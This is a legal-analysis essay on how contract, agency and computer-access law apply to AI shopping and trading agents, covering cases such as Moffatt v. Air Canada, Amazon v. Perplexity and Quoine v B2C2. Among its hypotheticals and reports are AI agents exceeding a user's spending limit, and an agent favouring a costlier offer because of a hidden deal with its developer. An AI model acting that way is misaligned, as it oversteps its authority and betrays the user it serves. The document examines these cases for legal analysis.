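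The same could happen with the workstation. If its market price rose to $5,600 after the order, the user could ratify the purchase and keep it. If the price fell, she could produce her $500 instruction and reject it. Modern agency law restricts this tactic. The other party can generally withdraw before ratification, and a material change in circumstances may prevent ratification. But the shop wouldn't know it needed to withdraw, because only the user and perhaps the developer had seen the instruction.

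An authority rule would work better if sellers could check an agent's limits before accepting an order. Tech Policy Press describes a European format for attesting authority that third parties could verify, but its use depends on further legal measures and an unsettled timetable.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

The authority rule determines who bears a loss after it has happened. A principal would rather prevent the loss, and economists and lawyers have long studied how to do this when an agent knows more than the principal or has different interests. For example, an employer might pay a purchasing manager a bonus for savings, audit the accounts and sue the manager for taking bribes.

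Kolt argues that these methods of incentive design, monitoring and enforcement "might not be effective" for AI agents, because the agents' decisions can be impossible to interpret and the agents operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

A user can't motivate a shopping agent with pay or the threat of a lawsuit. The developer influences its behaviour through training, which the user doesn't control. She can read a log of purchases, but the agent may make hundreds of choices while she reads about one, and the log might not show the real reason for any of them.

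Kolt's argument weakens one defence of the tool rule, that it is fair for the user to bear the loss because she can supervise the agent. It also creates a problem for the authority rule, because telling an agent that it has no legal power to spend more than $500 does not stop it from placing a larger order. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

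Rules about authority also don't address disloyalty. Marla's agent could overpay for a phonograph without exceeding her limit, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar agent that picks the more expensive offer because its developer has a deal with the seller. Such an agent stays within its authority, so Kerr's remedy doesn't help the user. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but Kerr left out the part of agency law that includes that duty.

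Lee thinks existing agency law also cannot adequately deal with developers' hidden influence over agents, but would adapt it rather than abandon it. This seems a better use of the analogy than deciding whether software resembles an employee, because the developer can owe duties and can often pay damages.

Kolt's points about unpredictability do not necessarily favour the user. Blycha and colleagues argue that negligence law usually requires that someone could foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would occur. Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are now public, so a business that deploys one can't use its unpredictability as an excuse. Contract law uses different tests, but the same point makes it harder for a user to deny responsibility for a surprising purchase.

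### Legal status and the Delaware proposal

Giving the machine legal status might seem to fill the gap left by the authority rule, since there would be another party to sue. Allen and Widdison considered three reasons for it. One was that a conscious machine might have a moral claim to rights, but they thought this was irrelevant to trade because the computer had no interest of its own in the bargain. Another was that personhood might reflect how people dealt with the machine. People already said that a chess computer played chess by itself, and they might come to say that a trading computer made its own agreements.

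The third reason was convenience. The law treats a ship as a person for some purposes so that people with claims arising from its business can have it arrested, and this does not require anyone to believe that the ship has a personality. Allen and Widdison thought that treating a computer as a person offered fewer such advantages at the time, but they expected pressure for legal status to grow as traders gave computers more autonomy.

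Kerr identified an advantage of personhood for users. If an autonomous device made an offer that no human could reasonably have foreseen, the law could treat the device as the person who made it and release the user. The problem for the shop in the $5,000 case is that it would then have a valid contract with a program that owned nothing.

If the law treated a program as a legal person, it might be hard to identify that person. Allen and Widdison asked whether it would be the hardware or the software, and what would happen if different people maintained parts of it in different places. They thought a register could solve this but would cost too much. Traders willing to register a computer could get most of the same benefits by signing an interchange agreement.

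In 1996 another lawyer, Curtis Karnow, proposed a "Turing Registry" that would combine registration with insurance. A developer would submit an agent for certification and pay a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence, because a more intelligent agent would pose a greater risk. Websites would refuse to deal with uncertified agents. Kerr doubted that unintended contracts were common enough to justify the expense, and noted that Karnow was more concerned with injuries and negligence.

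The objection about interchange agreements was stronger when most automated trade took place between regular partners. Such agreements don't help a shop that receives an order from an agent it has never encountered. Blycha and colleagues have revived the idea of a register, but without personhood. They would register AI systems as legal objects tied to identified legal persons, so the shop would at least know whom to pursue. They would also check the authority for each action as it happens.

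Delaware is considering placing the AI system inside a company instead. The state's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company would let an AI agent manage a business's day-to-day affairs, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The company would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. Norm Ai, a legal AI company, is leading the project with the office of Delaware's Secretary of State.

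Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, set out the idea in *Fortune* in July 2026. They argued that AI systems were becoming able to negotiate contracts and pay suppliers without continuous human direction, and wrote, "The answer is to wrap AI in legal form." The idea was still a proposal at the end of that month.

Having software run a company avoids some of the difficulties Allen and Widdison found. The company has a registered name, can own property and can be a party to a contract, whichever software runs it. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the software had a will, just as it doesn't need to find that an ordinary company has a will separate from those of the people who run it.

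The company might also be the defendant missing from the $5,000 case. If the user hired an Artificial Intelligence Company to buy her computer, the company would be a legal person, so it could presumably be her agent in the full legal sense. It could owe her a duty of loyalty, and the shop could sue it for claiming authority it didn't have.

The value of that claim would depend on the company's assets. Suppose instead that the company bought the $5,000 workstation for itself on credit and had only $500. Even if the shop recovered the machine and sold it for $4,000, it would be $1,000 short. It could collect the company's $500 but would lose the other $500. Whoever set up the company would normally lose no more than the company's original $500.

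The main danger of giving AI systems legal status is that a business could put a little money into a separate company, let an AI system make risky bargains there, and take the profits while leaving large losses to others. Ordinary companies create the same temptation, and courts occasionally make owners who have abused the corporate form pay for the losses. But an AI system could make many commitments before anyone noticed that the money had run out.

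Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would reduce the danger, and a sandbox would let Delaware find out how much was enough. Some sellers could protect themselves by demanding payment in advance. This would be harder for a supplier that has to deliver on credit, and a person injured by the company's activities would have had no chance to ask for any protection.

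## Whose act is it? What courts have held

American courts have applied section 9 of UETA many times, but mostly to decide which person clicked a button or typed a name. The arguments about tools, validity and authority concern disputes in which everyone knows which program acted but the parties disagree about who is responsible for what it did. Few judges have faced such a dispute. The closest decisions involve web crawlers, an airline's chatbot and an AI shopping assistant, and none of them depended on a statute about electronic agents.

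### Proving who signed

Ernesto Ruiz sued his employer, the California car dealer Moss Bros., for unpaid wages and missed breaks, on behalf of himself and his colleagues. The company asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to the law firm AALRR's *California Court of Appeal Refuses to Enforce Electronically Signed Employment Arbitration Agreement*. The company relied on a 2011 agreement with "Ernesto Zamora Ruiz (Electronic Signature)" printed under the signature line. Ruiz did not recall signing it.

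The trial court held that the printed name did not prove that the signature was Ruiz's act, as section 9 requires, and the California Court of Appeal agreed in December 2014. The company's witness, Mary Main, had asserted that Ruiz signed the agreement but had not said how she knew. According to a passage of the judgment reproduced by Shaw Law Group (2015), she did not explain that only a person using Ruiz's login and password could have put his name on the form, or that the time printed beside it, 11:47 a.m. on 21 September 2011, was when he signed.

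This would not have been hard to supply. The *Ruiz* court said that the burden of authenticating an electronic signature "is not great" (quoted in Trellis' *Agreement Formalized by Electronic Means*). Two years later, in *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group*, an employer supplied it in a declaration that the court accepted. Orrick (2016) reports that the declaration covered the employee's unique credentials, the date and time, and the address of the computer that sent the signature.

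California judges have since disagreed about how different a typed name is from a handwritten one. In *Gamboa v. Northeast Community Clinic* (2021), one court called it a "distinction without a legal difference". Watson reports in *California Court of Appeal Calls Into Question Evidentiary Value of Electronic Signatures* that the court in *Iyere v. Wise Auto Group* (2023) expressly rejected that remark. People can usually recognise their own handwriting, but a typed name looks the same whoever typed it. Watson advised businesses to consider going back to pen and paper. Employers have continued to lose these cases, including *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture*, which Slater discusses in *Another Blow to E-Signed Arbitration Agreements in California*.

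In these decisions, the courts treated the software as a recording device and asked who was using it. They did not address programs that sign on someone's behalf, and AI agents may make the evidence the courts relied on less useful. Suppose a new employee gives her agent her password and asks it to deal with her onboarding paperwork, and the agent accepts an arbitration agreement she never sees. The employer can show that somebody used her login at 11:47. In *Espejo*, that kind of evidence was enough to connect the signature to the employee, but here it would show only that either she or her agent signed.

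The employer would then also have to establish that the act of the employee's agent counts as her own. The official comments to UETA support this by calling the agent her tool, and a court would probably agree here, since she asked for the paperwork to be done. But *Ruiz* and its successors offer no authority on this point. They also concern whether she signed at all, so they would not help her argue that she could not have expected an arbitration clause.

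### The drafters' invitation

UETA's drafters suggested in 1999 that courts might one day interpret "electronic agent" to recognise autonomous machines. No court appears to have done so. In August 2026, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents. Its opinion does not mention UETA. The judges in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* did not have to consider autonomous machines, because the trading programs in that case followed fixed rules.

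This is partly because the definition already seems to cover learned agents, so lawyers have had little reason to ask for a new interpretation. The sums are also small. A shopper whose agent orders the wrong shoes will probably return them or complain to her card company, and many websites' terms send any remaining disputes to arbitration, where the results are usually private.

The silence gives defenders of the tool rule only weak evidence that it works, because nobody seems to have litigated the cases in which the rule looks harsh, such as a consumer's agent giving up a right she never thought about. Judges have not heard the kinds of cases that critics fear either. Courts have instead had to consider whether a company can be bound by terms that only its software received.

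### Terms that only software received

Register.com sold Internet domain names and had to let the public look up who had registered each one. Verio, a web hosting company, built a robot that queried Register.com every day and collected new registrants' contact details for its sales staff. Each answer came with a notice that anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for mass marketing.

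Verio argued in *Register.com v. Verio* that it had never agreed to Register.com's terms, because the notice came with the data, after each query was complete. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against Verio in 2004, though it thought the argument might have worked for a company that made only occasional queries. Judge Leval compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price on a sign only as he leaves. The visitor may have an excuse on the first day, but not on later days, when he already knows the price.

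Verio admitted that it knew the terms, so the court did not need to decide what legal effect the robot's receipt of the notice would have had alone. Nobody disputed that the robot's queries were Verio's acts. The case supports a fairly limited rule, that a business can accept terms by continuing to run its software once its people know about them. The panel's third judge, Fred Parker, did not accept even this rule. He died before the decision, but the court published his draft opinion, which would have reached the opposite result.

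*Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007) came closer to a case in which only software had seen the terms. Suzanne Shell's website warned that anyone who copied it was entering into a contract to pay $5,000 a page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that copies websites automatically with programs called crawlers, had copied hers dozens of times between 1999 and 2004. It removed the pages when she objected. She then demanded $100,000, and the Archive asked a federal court to declare that it had not infringed her copyright.

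Shell countersued for breach of contract, among other things. The Archive answered that a program had made the copies and that no person there had seen her terms or agreed to them. In February 2007 Judge Lewis Babcock, in Colorado, dismissed her claims of conversion, civil theft and racketeering but let the contract claim continue. A judge at that stage generally assumes that the facts a party alleges are true, so the ruling established only that Shell might be able to prove a contract. The two sides settled in April, before the court decided whether there was one.

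Section 14 of UETA would have given Shell part of an argument, since the crawler was arguably the Archive's electronic agent and the server that answered it was arguably Shell's. But that section only removes the objection that no person was aware of the terms. Shell would still have had to show that requesting a page amounted to agreement. Because a crawler requests every page it can find, whatever the terms on it, its request is poor evidence that anyone wanted to pay $5,000.

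An AI agent is a little different because its language model processes a shop's terms as part of the page's text. The agent could summarise them for its user or buy from another shop because of them. If it goes ahead with the purchase, a court could more easily treat that as a response to the terms. But the user still hasn't read them. In *Thornton*, the English car park case, the judges required fair notice of an unusual condition, and a sentence on a page that no person opened seems worse notice than terms posted on a pillar.

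This is a problem for the tool argument. If an electronic agent were legally its user's agent, the law would often treat the user as knowing the information it received while acting for her. A tool such as a typewriter or fax machine does not give its owner knowledge in this way. A shop that wanted to hold the user to unusual terms would therefore do better with the agency analysis that Kerr proposed largely to protect users. Defenders of the tool rule can reply that people are regularly bound by contracts they haven't read, but the people courts have held to such contracts usually had a chance to read them.

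### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned what an airline's chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to a page stating the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the reduction after travel.

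Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, flew, and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. One of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline argued that he could have followed the link and found the correct policy.

He took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

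The separate-entity theory is Rivers's summary of what Air Canada's argument amounted to, though news reports often describe it as the airline's defence. Air Canada had apparently not developed the idea. Rivers still had to address it to find the airline liable, but he did so briefly. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tool argument would lead to the same result, but on a different legal basis. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that depends on carelessness. Rivers held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

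Under the tool rule, the program's statement is the company's statement, so the company's care is irrelevant. Under *Moffatt*, however, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors promptly might have a defence. The remedy also differs, because a customer who proves that a promise is a term of the contract can hold the company to it, while Moffatt recovered the money he lost by believing the chatbot's answer.

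Rivers did not apply an electronic transactions statute, and Canada's uniform act has no attribution rule he could have applied. Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been choosing among prepared answers or generating new ones, and the decision does not depend on which. *Moffatt* is therefore decent evidence that a tribunal will not let a business disown the program that answers its customers, but it is not a ruling on machines that learn. It does not bind other courts, and it concerned a seller's own program. The acts of a buyer's agent are harder to attribute because the buyer usually uses software that belongs to someone else.

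### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over shopping agents raised this question directly. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user might tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next.

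Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store, and it repeated this after the launch. It particularly objected that the Assistant did not identify itself. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a short text that describes the software making the request. If Comet had used this string to disclose that an AI agent was active, Amazon could have blocked the agent.

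Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported the next day. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint that trespass by code "rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Perplexity had already published a blog post accusing Amazon of bullying.

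Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 to deal with hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. Amazon allowed customers to enter their own accounts but had told Perplexity to stay away. The outcome therefore depended on whether the customer or Perplexity was entering the account when the Assistant opened a page.

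At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney tentatively ruled in Amazon's favour but indicated that the decision was close. On 9 March she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to protect a party while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took practical effect, because she delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

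On appeal, the companies disagreed about whose act it was. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout, and argued that the software has no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do". Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Neither company suggested that the Assistant itself was responsible.

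### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the computer fraud act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The opinion is by Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, and its reasoning on access is short:

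1. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
2. To access a computer is to enter it, under an earlier Supreme Court decision.
3. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but they do not communicate directly with Amazon's.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

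Smith found the precedents only partly useful. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to generate messages on Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. But the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether that access was authorized. In a 2022 case about the browser extension UpVoice, a trial court found no access, but UpVoice passively recorded what users saw, and the Assistant does more.

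The act's criminal penalties also counted against Amazon, because courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the person facing liability, and they interpret this act the same way in civil cases. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in, and thought it unlikely that Congress intended this. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it too is concerned with the person who gains access or causes it.

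Defenders of the tool argument can fairly cite the opinion. A federal appeals court called the Assistant a tool and treated the person who gave it the task as the one who acted, even though the Assistant plans its own route through a website.

In the contract examples, however, calling the agent a tool makes the user liable to the shop, whereas in Amazon's case it protected the company that built the tool. The court did not have to decide whether a shopper must pay for something she did not want, or whether she accepts every term that the Assistant accepts. It came closest when it discussed Amazon's evidence that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith considered this harm to Amazon rather abstract, partly because the users had chosen to use the Assistant.

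Some of the reasoning would not carry over to contract law. Contract law has no presumption in favour of the party facing liability. Which computer connected to which was also important to the Ninth Circuit, but it rarely matters in contract. If Perplexity ran the whole browser on its own servers and logged in to Amazon from there, it would have a much weaker argument that it had not entered Amazon's computers, even if the shopper's instructions and the purchase were identical. Under section 9 of UETA, where the software ran should make little difference to whether the order was the shopper's act.

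Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that it had not considered whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims. On different facts, Perplexity might also control the Assistant enough to be the one gaining entry. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to succeed.

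The reference to control may prove the most important of these reservations. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomed the decision as an improvement on the trial court's. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that a provider might cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. He compared the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by routing their requests through many Internet addresses.

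A test based on control would suit critics such as Lee, who argues that developers keep a hidden influence over what their agents do, but it would be hard to apply. Perplexity's servers direct how the Assistant navigates each page, which suggests considerable control, but the user decides what it shops for. In a computer access case, a court may have to choose either Perplexity or the user as the one responsible for the access. Contract law can be more flexible, because a court could hold the user to the purchase and still make the developer compensate her.

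### The turn to contract

Treating the user as the one who enters the store may also expose her to claims. Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, a commentary on the trial court's ruling published by the privacy association IAPP, had already argued that if anyone was breaking those terms, it was the customers. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to third parties such as Perplexity.

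Amazon's wording is in effect a private rule of attribution. An agent's acts count as the customer's if the customer allowed it to act, whether or not the customer programmed it, knew what it would do or intended each step. UETA leaves room for this, because under section 9 the effect of an electronic record depends partly on the parties' agreement. A large shop can therefore settle by contract some of what the legislatures left open, and will tend to do so in its own favour.

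On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions and unintended consequences of AI agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stood.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this, it might affect the fraud claims as well, since the court ruled on the record before it and left open a different result on new facts. The contract claims face the difficulty that IAPP identified.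 Amazon would presumably have to show that Perplexity itself agreed to the conditions, or that it is liable for getting customers to break them.

That same weekend Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup notice from Amazon that it had not authorized the agent and that letting it continue would break conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

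The popup gives Amazon a better argument about notice than Shell had with her warning to crawlers. A shopper who sends Muse back after seeing the popup knows that Amazon objects. Meta knows too, because it declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Both are in much the same position as Verio after its first few queries, regardless of how the software processed the terms.

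## Whose knowledge counts when programs trade by mistake

In the dispute over Muse, Meta and the shoppers who had seen Amazon's popup knew what Amazon objected to, so a court could hold them to that knowledge without asking what the software had understood. Disputes over mistakes are harder. At common law, someone who accidentally agrees to absurd terms can usually get out of the contract only if the other side knew about the error or had reason to know. When two programs make the deal, there may be no person on either side who knew about it.

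### Why the other side's knowledge matters

The knowledge requirement follows from the objective test of assent. A buyer can rely on a mispriced offer if they honestly take it at face value, but not if they have noticed the mistake. Without a requirement like this, anyone who regretted a bargain could get out of it by saying they had been confused.

Singapore's courts distinguish two degrees of knowledge. If the buyer actually knew that the seller was mistaken about a fundamental term, there is no contract. If the buyer only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but the buyer must also have behaved unconscionably. (English judges doubt that this second kind of relief exists.)

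The mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract, not just the reasons for making it. *Smith v Hughes*, the source of the objective test, was about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats thinking they were old. The farmer could hold him to the purchase even if he knew that the trainer believed the oats were old, but not if he knew that the trainer thought the farmer was *promising* old oats.

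*Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005) shows how this works when the buyers are people. According to the summary in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), an employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. By the next morning, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The first plaintiff had realised that the offer was too good to be true and told his friends, who ordered too. The shop refused to deliver, and the Court of Appeal held that there were no contracts because each plaintiff had known about the mistake.

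The shop took the orders through a website, but the evidence was traditional. The buyers had seen the price and thought about it before ordering, and a judge could infer what they knew from their backgrounds and behaviour. If they had left the buying to software, the judge would have had no human decision about the price to examine at the time of the order.

### A night on Quoine's exchange

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded there as a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other users can find someone to trade with. It made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. B2C2, an English company, was another market maker, and its software traded around the clock on fifteen exchanges.

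The trouble began with a change of passwords:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some logins but forgot to update its quoting program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the alert for such failures was off.
2. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the existing orders.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts at what it would cost to buy the ether back from the offers then available. By the evening of 19 April so few offers were left that the software concluded the customers might be unable to repay.
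4. At 11.31 p.m. it began buying ether for Pulsar at the best price available. It paid about 0.04 bitcoin per ether at first, which was the going rate, and as much as 1 bitcoin once the cheaper offers had gone.
5. At 11.52 p.m. B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. These were now the cheapest offers on the exchange, and its software accepted them for both customers.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, 250 times the market rate. Pulsar's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 from it because the exchange's designers had not included a check on the customer's balance.

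Maxime Boonen, a founder of B2C2 who had written nearly all of its software, set the price of 10 bitcoin. The program normally calculated its prices from the best twenty offers on the exchange. It would have failed without any offers, so Boonen gave it a fallback, which he called a deep price. He first set this close to infinity, later reduced it to about 50 bitcoin per ether, and settled on 10 in June 2016, partly so that the exchange would not reject it. He told the court that he had wanted a price B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it.

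At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades the same day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued because a filled order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms.

Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website a month earlier, saying it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". This might have covered the trades, but the courts held that Quoine had not given users proper notice that the statement was changing their contract. Its remaining defence was that its two customers had bought the ether by mistake. Although Quoine was not a party to those purchases, the Court of Appeal assumed without deciding that it could rely on the mistake.

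### The programmer's state of mind

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender. If a court needed to know what someone intended a blender to do, it would ask the cook who put in the ingredients and pressed the button. But trading software acts long after someone sets it up, and the person who switches it on does not decide its prices. Thorley therefore looked to the programmer, who had made the software work as it did.

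Quoine had argued that if the parties had met on the floor of an exchange that night, B2C2 would have realised that nobody would knowingly pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. Thorley thought this imagined meeting was artificial, since everyone had chosen to trade without people. Quoine had also cited Scholz, and Chopra and White, on whether software could be its user's legal agent. Thorley declined to decide that question and found for B2C2.

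In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges agreed with the trial judge about the contract. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote that, where deterministic programs make a contract, a court must examine what their programmers knew from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. The period extends beyond the writing because someone might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. For the same reason, the knowledge of someone who only runs the program can count.

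The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that mistake.

On the evidence, Boonen was not trying to exploit a mistake. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in an uncertain market. He thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was unlikely, but he had not assumed that only an error could cause one, and he learned of Quoine's fault after the trades. Thorley called the fallback price "opportunistic" but not sinister. The morning email did not help Quoine, because it was written after the trades and did not show what B2C2 had known beforehand. The majority thought it suggested, if anything, that Boonen was surprised.

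The majority also doubted that the customers had made the kind of mistake the defence requires. Both programs had done what their designers intended, so the customers were not mistaken about the price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which resembles the trainer's private belief about the oats. This was probably enough to defeat the defence at common law, so the test of the programmer's knowledge was partly an additional ground. That test is still the part of the judgment that matters most for later cases.

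The law professors Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judgment, arguing that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. They thought it would be wrong if trading through software therefore gave a firm complete immunity. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the *type* of mistake. That answers the objection about timing, but the words "only ever" leave the test very strict. Read literally, the test would protect a programmer who expected nine in ten acceptances to be errors and the tenth to come from a genuine buyer in a panic.

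### The missing statute

Under Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act, which is based partly on the UN convention of 2005, a contract between two automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what they did. The Court of Appeal did not mention the act in its judgment. It applied common law, including *Thornton* and a 2007 English case about insurance software, to find that the trades were contracts. In the English case, brokers typed in customers' details and the program issued policies that bound insurers who did not yet know about them.

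The act would have led to the same conclusion, but it would not have helped with the mistake. It does not specify whose knowledge counts, and it gives the right to withdraw an input error only to a person dealing with a machine. This supports the view that such statutes settled little beyond validity, since the courts could do without the statute and the parties spent most of their effort on a question it leaves open.

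### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term in the usual sense, because the programs had worked mechanically. But he thought the error was as fundamental as the one over the printers, and that equity was flexible enough to deal with it.

His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trades came from a fundamental error. The answer would be the same whether the trader was watching that night or reading the results the next day. The error was "doubly obvious" in this case because Boonen had looked at the trades and reported a breakdown.

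Mance objected that Thorley's approach left out the most important evidence. When people make a deal, a judge considers the state of the market, which may explain a strange price or show that it must be an error. Thorley had looked only at what Boonen believed in advance, which excluded what happened on 19 April. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think traders had accepted the risk of being held to an obvious malfunction.

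Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the same problem would have arisen if a mouse had eaten a cable. Equitable relief would also allow a court to protect anyone who had innocently bought the bitcoin from B2C2. B2C2's software had resold slightly under a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this prevented cancellation.

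The majority answered that the parties had agreed to let their programs make contracts and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. A court that asked how a person would have reacted would be giving them that review afterwards. This is a serious point in a market where programs may resell within seconds. But the majority's test produced little certainty in this case. It required a trial at which experts examined B2C2's code and Boonen explained why he had lowered a number from 50 to 10, while Mance's test would mainly have required the market price.

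Article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law, the optional rule on unexpected actions, also includes an objective test, based on what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known.

### The German cases

German law depends less on what the other side knew. A party whose declaration did not express what they meant can generally avoid the contract, even if the other side was unaware of the error. They must then compensate the other side for relying on the contract, unless the other side knew or should have known about the error.

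The German Federal Court of Justice applied this to a mispriced notebook computer in January 2005. The seller had entered a price of €2,650, but a fault in the software that copied it to the seller's website changed it to €245. A customer ordered the notebook, received an automatic confirmation and took delivery. The court allowed the seller to avoid the sale. It treated the fault as if the seller had mistyped the price, so the seller did not have to prove that the customer had noticed the error.

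This rule would solve many of the cases that are difficult in Singapore, but it probably wouldn't have helped Quoine's customers. Their orders to buy at the best available price reached the market as the exchange intended. German law usually gives no relief for a mistake in the reasoning behind a declaration, and a court might well have treated their assumption about the exchange as that kind of mistake. The same difficulty could arise with a learned agent. If it had set the notebook's price at €245 because it predicted that this would attract customers, the error would have been in the pricing decision rather than in copying the figure.

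In October 2012 the same court considered the case of a customer who booked flights for two people and entered "not yet known" as the second passenger's name, although the airline's website indicated that customers could not change names later. The airline's system confirmed the booking and collected the fare. The court held that there was no contract to carry a second passenger. It interpreted the customer's entry as a human recipient would reasonably have understood it, regardless of how the airline's system was likely to process it.

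That is close to Mance's approach, although it concerns the meaning of a message rather than a mistake. In both, the judge asks how a sensible person would have understood events that no person saw. The booking system failed because it accepted any letters in the name field. A modern language model would probably have recognised that "not yet known" was not a name, so the machine and a person might have read the message the same way.

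### A learned agent in B2C2's place

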